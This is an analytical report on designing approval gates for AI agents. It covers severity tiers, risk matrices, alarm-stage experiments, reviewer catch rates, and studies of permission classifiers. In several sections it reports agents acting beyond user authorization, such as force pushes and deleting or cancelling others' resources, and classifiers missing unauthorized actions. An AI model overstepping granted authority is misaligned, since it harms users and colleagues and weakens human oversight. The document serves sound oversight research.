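*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a business system that raises an action's risk by one level if the action touches another brand's records. The system can look up which brand a record belongs to, so the rule works every time. But an extra level doesn't help with consent unless it also changes who approves the action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) records such facts separately, alongside each deployment's autonomy tier: whether actions are reversible, how they affect customers and markets, and how many parties they reach.

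The arithmetic suggests a different job for each property. Reversibility bears on whether an undo can replace approval, magnitude on how much review is worth buying, and affected parties on whom to ask. This division is an inference from the examples, and nobody has tested it in a deployment. Applied to the five test cases, it gives:

| Action | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a scratch file | Run | Nobody needs to |
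| Paying $1,000, with an hour to recall it | Run and report | The user, afterwards |
| Paying $1,000 with no recall | Ask first | The user |
| Restarting the shared server | Ask first | Whoever is responsible for the server |
| Emailing 3,000 customers' records | Get a second approval | Someone responsible for the customers' data |

The harm in the last two rows has to be estimated in dollars. If an hour of a colleague's time is worth $60, the restart could cost $600, which is enough to justify a $2 question. If the leak does $3 of harm to each customer, the total is $9,000, just above the boundary for a second approver. The $60 and $3 figures are guesses, but the choice of approver doesn't depend on them.

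Each of the five actions gets a different treatment. A single label could still name the treatment for each action, but the labels wouldn't form a scale, because asking the server's administrator is no more or less severe than asking the user.

### Coarse inputs and coarse outputs

The limit on levels applies to the gate's final recommendation. The facts that go into it may need to be finer. In the first example, every action had a 1% chance of being wrong. If the chance is 20%, asking pays above about $17 and a second approver pays above $400. A gate that handles both kinds of action needs five bands of severity to choose among three responses:

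| Loss if wrong | If 1% likely to be wrong | If 20% likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Under $17 | Run | Run |
| $17 to $333 | Run | Ask the user |
| $333 to $400 | Ask the user | Ask the user |
| $400 to $8,000 | Ask the user | Second approver |
| Over $8,000 | Second approver | Second approver |

Each further value of the probability can add two more boundaries. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, gives a formula in which the boundary moves continuously. The assistant may hear "Order more milk" from a television, so it needs to estimate the probability *p* that an authorized user wants the order. Let *G* be the benefit of a correct action, *C* the cost of a wrong one and κ the cost of asking. If a question always settles the matter, acting is better than asking when

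*p* > 1 − κ / (*G* + *C*)

With κ at $2 and *G* at $10, the assistant should be 90% sure before taking an action that could cost $10, and 99.8% sure before taking one that could cost $1,000. It has only two choices, but it uses the dollar cost to pick between them, and rounding that cost to "high" or "low" would set the wrong confidence threshold for many actions.

Risk matrices show what can go wrong when a scheme rounds first and combines afterwards. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a colour or a rating. Tony Cox criticised the method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a grid from a US military standard to rate two fuel leaks:

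| Leak | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Fuel lost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ounce, five times an hour | Frequent | Negligible | Medium | 52.5 pounds |
| 10 pounds, once a week | Frequent | Marginal or critical | High | 10 pounds |

The grid gives the higher rating to the leak that loses less than a fifth as much fuel, because the category "frequent" covers both 840 leaks a week and one leak a week. Krisper says only that both leaks would "arguably" count as frequent, so another assessor might avoid the error.

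Cox also proved some general limits, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Suppose red is the top rating, green is the bottom, and every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. Then a red cell can't share an edge with a green one, so the grid needs at least three colours.

A yes/no gate can make this mistake when it applies separate cutoffs to probability and loss. Suppose a gate stops an action only if its chance of being wrong is over 50% and its possible loss is over $500. It stops an action with a 51% chance of losing $510, an expected loss of about $260, but allows one with a 49% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $490. A gate that multiplied the two numbers and applied a single cutoff to the result would avoid this mistake while still answering yes or no, so the example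 doesn't prove that yes/no gates can't work.

For a three-by-three grid, two more of Cox's conditions leave only one way to assign the three colours. The least likely row and the least severe column are green, the cell that is both most likely and most severe is red, and the other three cells are yellow. If the rows divide probability into equal thirds, every action with a 1% chance of error is green, whether the error would lose a scratch file or a company's database. A grid for agents would need rows that separate 1% from 0.1%.

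### Replies from defenders of matrices

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when severe events are rare and mild ones common. They used 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, which fitted that pattern, with a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. Even so, every infection that the matrix rated medium had a larger calculated risk than those it rated low. The team found reversed rankings only after adding four invented data points that were consistent with the trend. Risks within the low category still differed by a factor of 1,000.

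Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using matrices, with care. In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023) goes further and argues that critics choose badly designed grids and ignore the other evidence a competent assessor uses. Talbot says a matrix is cheap and helps people discuss and compare risks, and points out that Cox recommended caution and didn't call for abandoning matrices. Talbot's article promotes risk-assessment software, but its points are fair when a matrix is used in a meeting where people can question a strange result.

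They are less convincing for a gate. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* says the preferred practice is to treat colours as aids to a decision, and Vatanpour and colleagues warn against letting the matrix become the decision. But in an automatic gate, the rating is the decision unless the action goes to a person. A designer who has usable estimates of probability and loss should therefore combine them before rounding.

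If a person sees the levels, the labels affect how well they understand them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people in total. Each likelihood category in the matrices covered probabilities five times higher than the one before. People understood the matrices better when the labels also rose fivefold (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5.

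### What a finer signal is worth to an ideal gate

People who prefer scores can cite a theorem from David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Blackwell calls one signal more informative than another if it allows at least as good a result in every decision problem. He proves that this holds whenever someone could produce the second signal from the first without knowing anything more about the true situation.

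A gate that receives a score can compute any flag based on that score, so it can always do at least as well as a gate that receives only the flag. Often it does no better, just as the exact dollar figure did no better than three tiers in the first example.

The theorem doesn't rank two signals when neither can be derived from the other. For example, a flag for whether a payment can be recalled and a figure for its size are both useful, but which is more useful depends on the payments. Having both is at least as good as having either alone, which supports reporting such facts separately.

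Real gates don't meet the result's three assumptions: that the finer signal takes no extra resources to produce, that it is accurate, and that the gate makes full use of it.

A finer severity label requires someone to label the tools, or a model to rate each call while the agent waits. In the first example, the third tier saved $360 per 1,000 actions, or $0.36 per action. If producing the finer label cost more than that, the binary flag would be better.

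A noisy severity score from one model can be worse than an accurate flag from another. But doubt about the labels can also make extra levels more useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tests a guard that can only allow an action or send it to a person, using three labels (safe, needs approval and blocked). The study sets a penalty of 1 for a false alarm, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that should be blocked.

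With perfect labels, a binary flag would be enough for this guard, because both kinds of dangerous action go to a person. When the guard is unsure whether an action is safe, it also needs to know which kind of danger is possible. Under those penalties, an action that may need approval is worth reviewing if the chance that it does is above one in six. For an action that is either safe or one to block, a one-in-50 chance that it should be blocked is enough. Such doubt is probably common, since three AI personas standing in for reviewers agreed only moderately on Turan's 125 deliberately difficult actions.

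A gate's response, such as human review, may also get worse the more the gate uses it. In a simulation, Turan assumed that a reviewer was fully reliable for the first 25 requests and then made more and more mistakes. When the gate sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Turan didn't measure this fatigue in people, and the figures are high partly because Turan chose such hard cases.

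A finer score is useful when attention is limited, even if the gate has few responses to choose from. Suppose that 50 actions fall in the tier for asking the user, but the user has time for only 25. Half could lose $500 and half could lose $5,000. With the earlier figures, each question about a $500 action saves $1 on average, and each question about a $5,000 action saves $28. A gate that can rank the actions saves $700 by asking about the larger ones, while one that has only the tier must choose at random and saves about $363. The cutoff should also change with the number of free reviewers during the day, which a fixed tier doesn't allow.

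### Data that would settle the number

A company can work out how many levels its gate needs by measuring what each response costs, how often actions are wrong, how many errors each response catches, how large the losses are, and how much of a loss people recover after a report.

Catch rates are the easiest to get wrong, because an approval log doesn't show which approvals were mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the approval queue and counting how many reviewers catch under a normal workload. It also suggests tracking approvals per hour, the time spent on each, and how often reviewers overrule the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends comparing people's verdicts with the monitor's separately for each level of risk, and converting error rates into the number of cases people will have to review.

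A small test could settle how many levels the first example needs. If users caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Asking the user would become worthwhile at between about $290 and $400, and adding a second approver at between about $6,300 and $11,000. These boundaries would be uncertain, but three levels would be right for any catch rate between 50% and 70%.

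The company could then replay its logs with two neighbouring levels merged. If no action's response changes, one of the levels is redundant. Otherwise, the company can use the measured costs to estimate what the extra level is worth. It could also test whether a level is too broad by giving a random sample of actions at that level the next stronger response and comparing the errors caught with the extra cost.

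Logs help least at the top of the scale, because the most severe errors are rare. In the first example, one action in 100 could lose $100,000 and 1% of those actions are wrong, so an error of that size happens about once in 10,000 actions. The company would have to estimate such losses in advance from planted errors, rehearsed recoveries and incidents elsewhere.

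## What human reviewers do with extra levels

The cost calculation is based on the assumption that a reviewer catches the same share of errors whatever the prompt says. A "critical" label might make a reviewer stop and read a command they would otherwise have approved without reading. Reviewers might also skim past the labels on a five-level warning scale.

Most of the relevant experiments come from research on alarms in places such as control rooms and cockpits. A likelihood alarm has three or more stages that show how likely it is that something is wrong. These stages grade probability, not severity, so applying the results to severity labels is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for questions about how busy people handle an ordered set of labels, but less safe when the labels' meaning matters.

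### Two, three and four stages

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute went through an automatic quality check, and the student had five seconds to decide whether to repair each one that set off an alert. Students couldn't inspect the containers, so the alarm was their only evidence. Meanwhile, they had to calculate and send orders for chemicals. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 for each needless repair or missed fault.

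Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All three alarms were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones, and each gave 68 alerts and 32 green lights. They differed only in how they graded the alerts. The two-stage alarm showed red for all 68, and 43% of those containers were faulty. The three-stage alarm showed red for 16 (88% faulty) and yellow for the other 52 (29% faulty). The four-stage alarm split the yellow group into 18 amber alerts (50% faulty) and 34 yellow ones (18% faulty).

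| Alarm | Red alerts acted on | Amber alerts acted on | Yellow alerts acted on | All alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 38 of 68 | – | – | 38 of 68 |
| Three stages | 16 of 16 | – | 12 of 52 | 28 of 68 |
| Four stages | 16 of 16 | 12 of 18 | 1 of 34 | 29 of 68 |

Students ignored nearly half of the alerts from the two-stage alarm, a response researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Wrong decisions fell significantly with three stages and again with four. The drop came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults didn't differ significantly between the alarms.

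The response counts allow a rough estimate of needless repairs and missed faults, if we assume that students chose at random among alerts of the same colour. Per 100 containers, the two-stage alarm would lead to about 22 needless repairs and 14 missed faults, the three-stage alarm to 10 and 12, and the four-stage alarm to 9 and 10. Misses may therefore have fallen slightly, but groups of about 15 people are too small to show such a small drop reliably.

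Wiczorek and colleagues themselves had doubts about the fourth stage. Students acted on most red and amber alerts but almost no yellow ones, treating yellow much like green. The students may have reduced the four stages to two. In that case the improvement came from a better threshold for acting, and a two-stage alarm with the same threshold would have done as well. The limit on useful levels predicts this too, since the students could only repair a container or leave it.

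### A stricter two-stage alarm

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested that suspicion in *Do we really need more stages?* They repeated the experiment with 60 new students and added a fourth alarm. This two-stage alarm stayed silent whenever the four-stage alarm would have shown yellow, and its alerts were 69% reliable.

They judged each student and alarm together by sensitivity, or *d*′, a standard measure of how well a decision-maker tells two cases apart:

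*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a distance on the normal curve, and guessing gives a sensitivity of 0. The four-stage alarm gave significantly better sensitivity than the ordinary two-stage alarm, but the three-stage alarm did not. The strict two-stage alarm gave the best sensitivity and the fewest missed faults.

The last result can be explained by students acting on virtually all of the stricter alarm's alerts, even though that alarm misses more faults by itself. On the figures from the first experiment, it would miss about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, compared with 1 for the ordinary alarm. Those 7 would be nearly all the faults that students missed, whereas a student who acts on 56% of the ordinary alarm's alerts would miss about 14 in total.

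People often act on alerts at roughly the rate at which the alerts are true, which is a poor strategy when acting on a false alert is as bad as ignoring a true one. If 69% of alerts are true, someone who acts on 69% of them at random is right only 57% of the time, while someone who acts on all of them is right 69% of the time. People tend to move to the better strategy as alerts become more reliable. In an experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, the share of participants who acted on nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as reliability rose from 50% to 90%.

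The four-stage alarm still produced some of this benefit. Ten of its 14 users ignored most of the yellow warnings, and half of them treated amber like red, so many responded roughly as if they had the strict alarm. The rest didn't, which may be why the group did worse than students who had the strict alarm.

Another laboratory study suggests that adding stages stops helping beyond a certain point. In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) compared alarms with three, four and five stages, using 48 participants. People made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but four and five didn't differ significantly. They suggest that four is best. The study didn't include a strict two-stage alarm, so it can't separate the benefit of a fourth stage from that of a better-placed threshold.

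Zirk and colleagues don't expect designers to adopt the strict alarm widely, because a company could be held responsible for a fault that its alarm never signalled. They see four stages as a good compromise. A better reason for caution with agents is that some missed errors do more harm than others. The students lost the same 2 points for every missed fault, but the few errors that a strict gate lets through could include a leak of 3,000 customers' records.

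Zirk and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which graded alarms helped most when people were busy and real faults were rare. Both conditions probably hold for someone supervising an agent. A fault rate of 30% is very high by comparison.

### When people can check for themselves

The students had no way to check whether an alarm was true, but a person approving an agent's command can at least read it. Manzey and colleagues found that people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check each one. This weakens the analogy between the students and people reviewing agents' commands, although checking takes time from other work and a reviewer may not bother.

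In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) studied a task where people could check the advice against the images. Eighteen graduate students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of baggage, with advice from a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each student saw 100 images labelled only "Danger" or "Safe", and another 100 for which the system also used "Warning" and "Possible safe" when it was less certain.

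At 90% reliability, the system alone scored a sensitivity of 2.56. Students using two labels scored about 11% higher, but with four labels they scored only 1.87. At 70% and 80% reliability, the number of labels made no significant difference.

By Blackwell's result, an ideal decision-maker can't do worse with the extra labels. Zhou suggests that the ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion while adding little, because the system was nearly always right. The settings fit that explanation, since only 16 of 100 images would get one of the extra labels at 90% reliability, compared with 64 at 70%. But each reliability level had only six participants, so a couple of confused students could have changed the average a lot.

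Not every earlier study found a benefit from graded alerts either. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that three alert levels were no more helpful than two for student pilots using a system that warns of conflicts with other aircraft.

### From likelihood to severity

Unlike a red light in the chemical plant, which meant that the container was probably faulty, a "critical" label on an agent's action means only that a mistake would do serious harm, and most critical actions are exactly what the user wanted.

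In the cost example, 1% of actions at every level of loss were wrong, including at the $100,000 level. A reviewer who checked every action marked "critical" would find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. That makes the label a much less reliable alarm than the yellow warnings, which were right 18% of the time and the students almost completely ignored. If people respond to severity labels as they do to alarms, reviewers could start to ignore the top tier even when every label in it is accurate.

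Reviewers may respond differently from the students. A reviewer who knows that a wrong approval could cost $100,000 has a reason to look twice, which the students didn't have. Still, the comparison suggests that a severity label would hold reviewers' attention better if the gate also showed some sign that this particular action was wrong, such as a payee the company has never paid before.

### How often people catch dangerous commands

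The largest experiment on agent approvals used no severity labels. For a comparison with auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89%, including 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

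In the earlier calculation, asking the user was never the best option once the user caught less than about 6.3% of errors. If the catch rate falls to 5% by the fiftieth prompt, this middle response might be worth nothing by then. However, the decline may not be entirely due to fatigue, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those with shorter sessions.

Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful, though knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Every prompt offered the same choice to approve or refuse, so the experiment can't show whether two, three or five levels of warning would have raised the 13.6%.

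Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests for a single permission but 39% of the agent's plans. A low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness when most commands are harmless, and a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, the gap suggests that users will push back when they have an opinion about what they're being asked to approve, and a severity label doesn't give them one.

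Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve agents' actions without looking closely. About 64% said they often did so for at least one of seven types of action. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services, so developers seem to sort actions roughly by severity without labels.

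Developers who knew about the risks didn't report taking more care. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more careless approval for six of the seven types. These results are self-reported, and heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. But if knowing about an incident doesn't make people read more closely, it is hard to be confident that an orange label would.

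### When people choose the level

Users can also assign the levels themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

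One group approved every action by hand. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the person was asked |
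|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything by hand | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model screens first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User sets three-level rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The third group had three levels but mostly used "ask", which they chose for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that those rules sent back to them. Their 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreaching actions they applied to. Yan added people to the third group after the initial random assignment, and those who set "never" rules saw fewer prompts, so the approval rates aren't a clean comparison. Still, the third group got the least protection from the levels, even though it had the most say over them.

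The second group's results also fit poorly with the alarm research. Screening raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, which should have made people more suspicious, but they refused slightly fewer overreaching actions than the first group did. The session was short and nobody lost anything by approving, so people had little chance to learn that a prompt was now more likely to deserve a refusal.

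### What a prompt shows besides a level

Many approval prompts lack information more basic than a severity level. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some that read "Allow this action?" with no context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't included enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

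In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much better people judge requests when they have more information. Eighty volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe requests, using one of four prompt designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
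| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action and its arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Approvals of unsafe actions fell by 31 percentage points from the first design to the last, while approvals of safe actions fell by only six, so reviewers weren't just refusing more of everything. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, which only rearranged those facts, accounted for about eight points, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

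None of these designs had a severity label or told the reviewer whether the request broke the rules. A line such as "this sends 3,000 customers' records outside the company" conveys the same urgency as a "critical" label and also lets the reviewer notice that the address is wrong. The last design doubled the time each decision took, which is tolerable for ten prompts a day but unworkable for several hundred. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and people would probably read less carefully if almost all were safe.

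Turan argues that a tired reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action among hundreds of routine requests. Reducing the number of prompts may therefore have to come before adding severity levels. According to Anthropic figures in *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, running Claude Code in a sandbox and automatically approving actions that stay inside it removed 84% of prompts.

### The missing experiment

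No published experiment appears to have changed only the severity labels in an agent's approval prompts and measured what reviewers then caught. Anthropic's method of planting a dangerous command would suit one well. Each group would see the same commands in the same order, with a different addition to the prompt:

| Group | Addition to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A warning on the most severe 20% of actions |
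| 3 | A warning on the most severe 5% |
| 4 | Three tiers, using both of those cut-offs |
| 5 | No level, but a line stating whether the action can be undone, how much is at stake and who is affected |

Groups 2 and 3 are included because of the alarm studies. Without them, three tiers could outperform a badly placed flag, and readers would wrongly attribute the improvement to the extra level. If group 4 catches no more than the better of groups 2 and 3, the third tier adds nothing for reviewers. If group 5 does best, designers should focus on giving reviewers facts instead of grades.

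The experiment would need about 530 people per group, or 2,650 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, assuming a starting rate of 13.6% and one planted command per person. Developers working on their own projects would be better subjects than hired testers. Some planted commands should come early and others after 50 prompts, at random, to separate the effect of fatigue from differences between people.

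A few of the dangerous commands should also carry a label that is too low. Students using the strict alarm almost never acted when it was silent, and a reviewer who has learned to trust a "low" label may not read the command. Labels could then help reviewers catch more of the dangerous commands that are rated correctly but fewer of those rated too low, and the net effect would depend on how often the gate gets the rating wrong.

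The experiment would also need to count the harmless commands that people refuse, since a frightening label can raise the catch rate just by making people refuse everything. It should measure the total losses from the harmful commands people approve, as well as the number of those commands.

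## When misses come from context rather than severity

A gate can judge an action's severity correctly and still let the wrong action through. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure. It allowed the action because it found something in the session that looked like approval, and didn't check whether that approval covered the action.

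Anthropic doesn't say how many misses it examined. If they came from its set of 52 real overeager actions, there were only about nine, so "most" could mean as few as five. Anthropic also tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix the problem, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### "Clean up the PR"

A pull request (PR) is a set of code changes proposed for review. Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the PR", and the agent combines several saved steps into one. This rewrites the branch's history, so the shared server rejects an ordinary upload. The agent then proposes a force push, which replaces the server's copy of the branch. If a colleague has added work to the branch in the meantime, the force push would remove it from the shared copy.

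Now give the gate a severity scale from 1 to 5, and suppose it rates the force push 4.

| What the user said | Severity | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the PR" | 4 | Block, or ask |
| "Force-push this branch" | 4 | Allow |

Both rows have the same rating because the command would do the same damage. A gate that blocks every action rated 4 also blocks the one the user plainly asked for, and a gate that allows them all lets the command run on the vague request. A ten-level scale wouldn't separate the rows either, because the difference is in what the user said.

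An earlier approval can cause the same mistake. A user who allowed one force push this morning hasn't agreed to another this afternoon. Codex has a rule for one version of this problem. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action.

Research on agents' behaviour also suggests that severity is a poor guide to consent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks that an agent could finish either within the user's instructions or by going beyond them. Agents went beyond them in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, they did so almost as often when overstepping caused direct harm (17.9% of runs) as when it didn't (20.8%), so a gate can't depend on agents being more careful about consent when more is at stake.

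Clearer instructions made a much larger difference in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which compared pairs of scenarios with and without a declaration of consent in the prompt. Removing the declaration raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1%.

### A test of ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on requests whose aim was clear but whose limits were not. They used four jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For each job they wrote 32 prompts, 128 in all, by varying three things:

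- **Specificity**, in four steps. The clearest prompt named the exact job to cancel, while the vaguest said that a stale job "could use attention".
- **Reach**, in four steps, from one named target to a wide range that included other people's.
- **Risk**, in two steps, such as a test queue or a live one.

A fixed rule determined which targets each prompt authorized. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a language model compared each one with the list of authorized targets.

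| Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Low-risk prompts | 59 of 67 (88.1%) | 6 of 65 (9.2%) |
| High-risk prompts | 56 of 75 (74.7%) | 16 of 46 (34.8%) |

The overall false negative rate was therefore 81%. Auto mode runs some kinds of action without sending them to the classifier, including 93 of the 253 actions. Those 93 account for 51 of the 115 misses, which no severity scale could have prevented.

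Among the actions it checked, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorized ones and 32% of the authorized ones, so its verdicts had almost no relation to whether the user had agreed. The 32% figure is probably too high, because the agent often retried a blocked restart and each attempt counted separately.

Auto mode stopped 25% of unauthorized actions on high-risk prompts, compared with 12% on lower-risk ones, but it also stopped 35% of authorized actions, compared with 9%. The gate became stricter when the stakes were higher, but it didn't get better at telling authorized actions from unauthorized ones. A finer severity scale would let it adjust its strictness in smaller steps, but wouldn't help it make that distinction. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in high-risk cases instead of refusing outright.

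Surprisingly, auto mode missed more unauthorized actions at the narrowest reach, when the prompt named a single target (94.4%), than at the widest (77.6%). Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats large batches as suspicious but doesn't determine whether a particular target is the user's. This evidence is weak because the two uncertainty ranges overlap (83% to 100% and 66% to 89%), although Ji and colleagues say they don't. The mix of jobs also changed with reach, and within job cancellation alone the miss rate went from 57% to 46% and back up to 58% as the range widened. Miss rates showed no clear pattern with specificity, at 80.8% for the most explicit prompts, 72.7% at the next step and 87.8% for the vaguest.

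Some of the labels are doubtful too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44. In one published log, the judge model marked a change to a colleague's job as safe, then counted the log entry recording that job's cancellation as the miss.

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% come from different kinds of cases, so the gap between them doesn't show that the company understated its error rate. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other under similar names. Their 81% also includes actions that skip the classifier. Excluding those gives 70.3%, but the cases are still much harder than Anthropic's. Ji and colleagues make the same point and call their benchmark a stress test.

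### What more context changed

Because the classifier doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, it can lack facts it needs. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

Anthropic can instead supply selected facts directly. Added context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work, helped cut the miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

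The missing context mostly affects how severe an action is. Uploading private code to the team's own repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak. A command that discards unsaved changes does nothing if there are none, but may destroy a day's work if there are some. Without information about whether the repository is public, a gate can't rate the upload properly on any scale, and extra levels would only make an unreliable rating look more precise.

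Apollo's tests don't show how much the facts alone lowered the miss rate, because Anthropic also added rules on where secrets and confidential information may go. The attacks were also more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its model to do unprompted, so a lower miss rate on them doesn't mean that the classifier now interprets "clean up the PR" correctly.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Its system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox before approving it. A second model receives a short report of what the command did and answers "allow" or "block". If the answer is "block", Caper restores the earlier state.

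One example is a standard command that deletes a project's temporary files and rebuilds the project. In one folder it deletes only those files, but in another, a settings file makes it delete the source code and its history. An approver that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

One test compared Caper with six existing systems on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroyed a file. Each task was paired with a safe version that had the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the other systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe versions. Giving the approver a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while showing it the real effects reduced both.

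The researchers designed these tasks so that reading the command wouldn't reveal the harm, which favours Caper. But the approver still gave a yes or no, and the improvement came from the information it had. The method suits files better than money, because a sandbox can undo a deletion but not a payment that has already been sent. Caper therefore runs commands with the network switched off.

### Harm and consent on separate scales

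In its August review of flagged sessions, Anthropic scored harm from 0 to 10 and used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On a combined scale, a 5 could mean severe harm that the user had requested or moderate harm that the user had not requested.

Unrequested harm rated 7 or above occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on using 7 as the cutoff.

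It is much less certain that auto mode caused the gap. People who choose to review commands by hand may work on riskier systems. The sample also included only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Suppose that in 10,000 sessions of each mode, 10 were seriously harmful and the system flagged all 10. If it flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so readers can't check for this.

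Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, also separated overreach from severity. They cut real coding sessions partway through and had one model continue each session towards a tempting situation, such as one where the agent's own login fails and a colleague's login is in a nearby file. A judge then gave separate scores from 1 to 10 for how far the agent went beyond its instructions and how serious the consequences were. An agent that uploads finished work under a colleague's name could score high on the first scale and low on the second. Most of the 900 audits were uneventful, and about seven in ten got the lowest score.

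### Two hundred small deletions

Labeling each action separately also fails when harm builds up over many actions. The lethal trifecta combines different capabilities, but repeating one small action can also be dangerous. Suppose an agent misunderstands a request and deletes 200 customer records, one call at a time, and each wrong deletion costs $5 to fix. In the earlier cost example, asking the user was worthwhile only for losses above $333, so a gate that rates each call separately would let all 200 through. The same gate would prompt the user before a single command that deleted all 200 records, because that command would put $1,000 at risk.

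The deletions all rest on the same reading of the request, so either all of them are wrong or none is. With the earlier figures (a 1% chance of error, $2 to ask and a 60% chance that the user notices), the expected costs are:

| What the gate does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Runs all 200 without asking | $10.00 |
| Asks about every deletion | About $400 |
| Asks once, when the running total would pass $333 | $7.98 |
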